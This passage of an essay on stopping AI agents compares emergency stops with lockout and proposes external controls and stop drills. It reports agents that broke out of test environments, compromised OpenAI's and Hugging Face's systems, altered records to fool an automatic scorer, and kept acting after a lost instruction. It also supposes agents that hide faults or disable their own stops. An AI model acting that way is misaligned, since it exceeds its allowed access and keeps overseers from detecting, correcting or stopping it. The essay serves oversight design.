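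That change increases the time available from nine seconds to two days without requiring anyone to react faster. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". It does not help with every kind of harm. The rental firms still had to cope while their bookings were missing, and nobody can undo the theft of a password or private document.

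An AI system may also be harder to stop because it runs in many places. Suppose the agent in the example is one of 100 that all go wrong at once. If the supervisor can stop them all with a single control, they take an average of 8,000 actions in total before they stop. If the supervisor has to stop them one at a time, at 10 seconds each, the last runs for another 16.5 minutes and the total rises to about 24,500. The agents might also have started programs elsewhere that keep running after the agents stop.

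Lockout is a better model than the emergency stop. An agent's equivalents of a machine's energy sources are the computers it runs on and the credentials it can use, and somebody has to identify and cut off all of them. OpenAI had to do part of this work after the fact. Greenblatt notes that the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued past 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face had reached its peak.

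The comparison is weakest where an AI system might act to avoid being stopped. A wood chipper pulls just as hard whether or not somebody is reaching for the stop bar, so accident records and reaction tests contain no evidence about machines that hide faults or disable their own stops. An AI agent can in principle do both, and better stop buttons would not solve that problem.

The incidents give limited evidence of such behaviour. Yue's agent kept going, but a lost instruction is enough to explain that, and it stopped when she ended its processes. The agents in the Hugging Face case tried to alter records of what they had done, which could delay detection. According to Greenblatt, they were mainly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. METR had reported in June that agents routinely took deceptive or excessive actions to complete hard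 tasks, but that it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

These findings are somewhat reassuring about the systems people were using in mid-2026, but they cannot show how later systems will behave. A stop should therefore work from outside the agent, through controls and credentials the agent cannot change.

### Reasons to keep a human stop

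A stop that a person operates is still worth having for harm that develops slowly. OpenAI's staff had days to react between the first alert and the break-in. They needed to recognise what the alert meant, and someone needed the authority to halt the tests. A rule could help with both. For example, any sign of agents leaving their test environment could pause all related tests until a named person approves a restart.

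A human stop also covers harms that nobody thought to build a trigger for. Knight could have set an automatic limit on its positions because a trading firm knows that large unwanted positions are dangerous. It is harder to write such a limit for an agent that can send email, write programs and spend money, since the same action may be useful in one context and harmful in another. A person who understands the context may recognise the harm, though perhaps too late to prevent all of it.

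To design a stop, a company has to decide what counts as a safe halt, who may order one and what else must be cut off. It might otherwise leave these decisions until an emergency. Knight's staff had to make them while the router was still trading.

Companies could also test these stops more easily than machine builders can test theirs. Making a robot arm lurch at a worker would be dangerous, but a company could have an agent start a simulated deletion at a random moment in an ordinary week and record how long its supervisor took to stop it. Fifty such drills would give a rough success rate, with those nobody noticed counted as failures. Supervisors would have to treat every drill as real, and the company would have to keep the records where the agents could not edit them.
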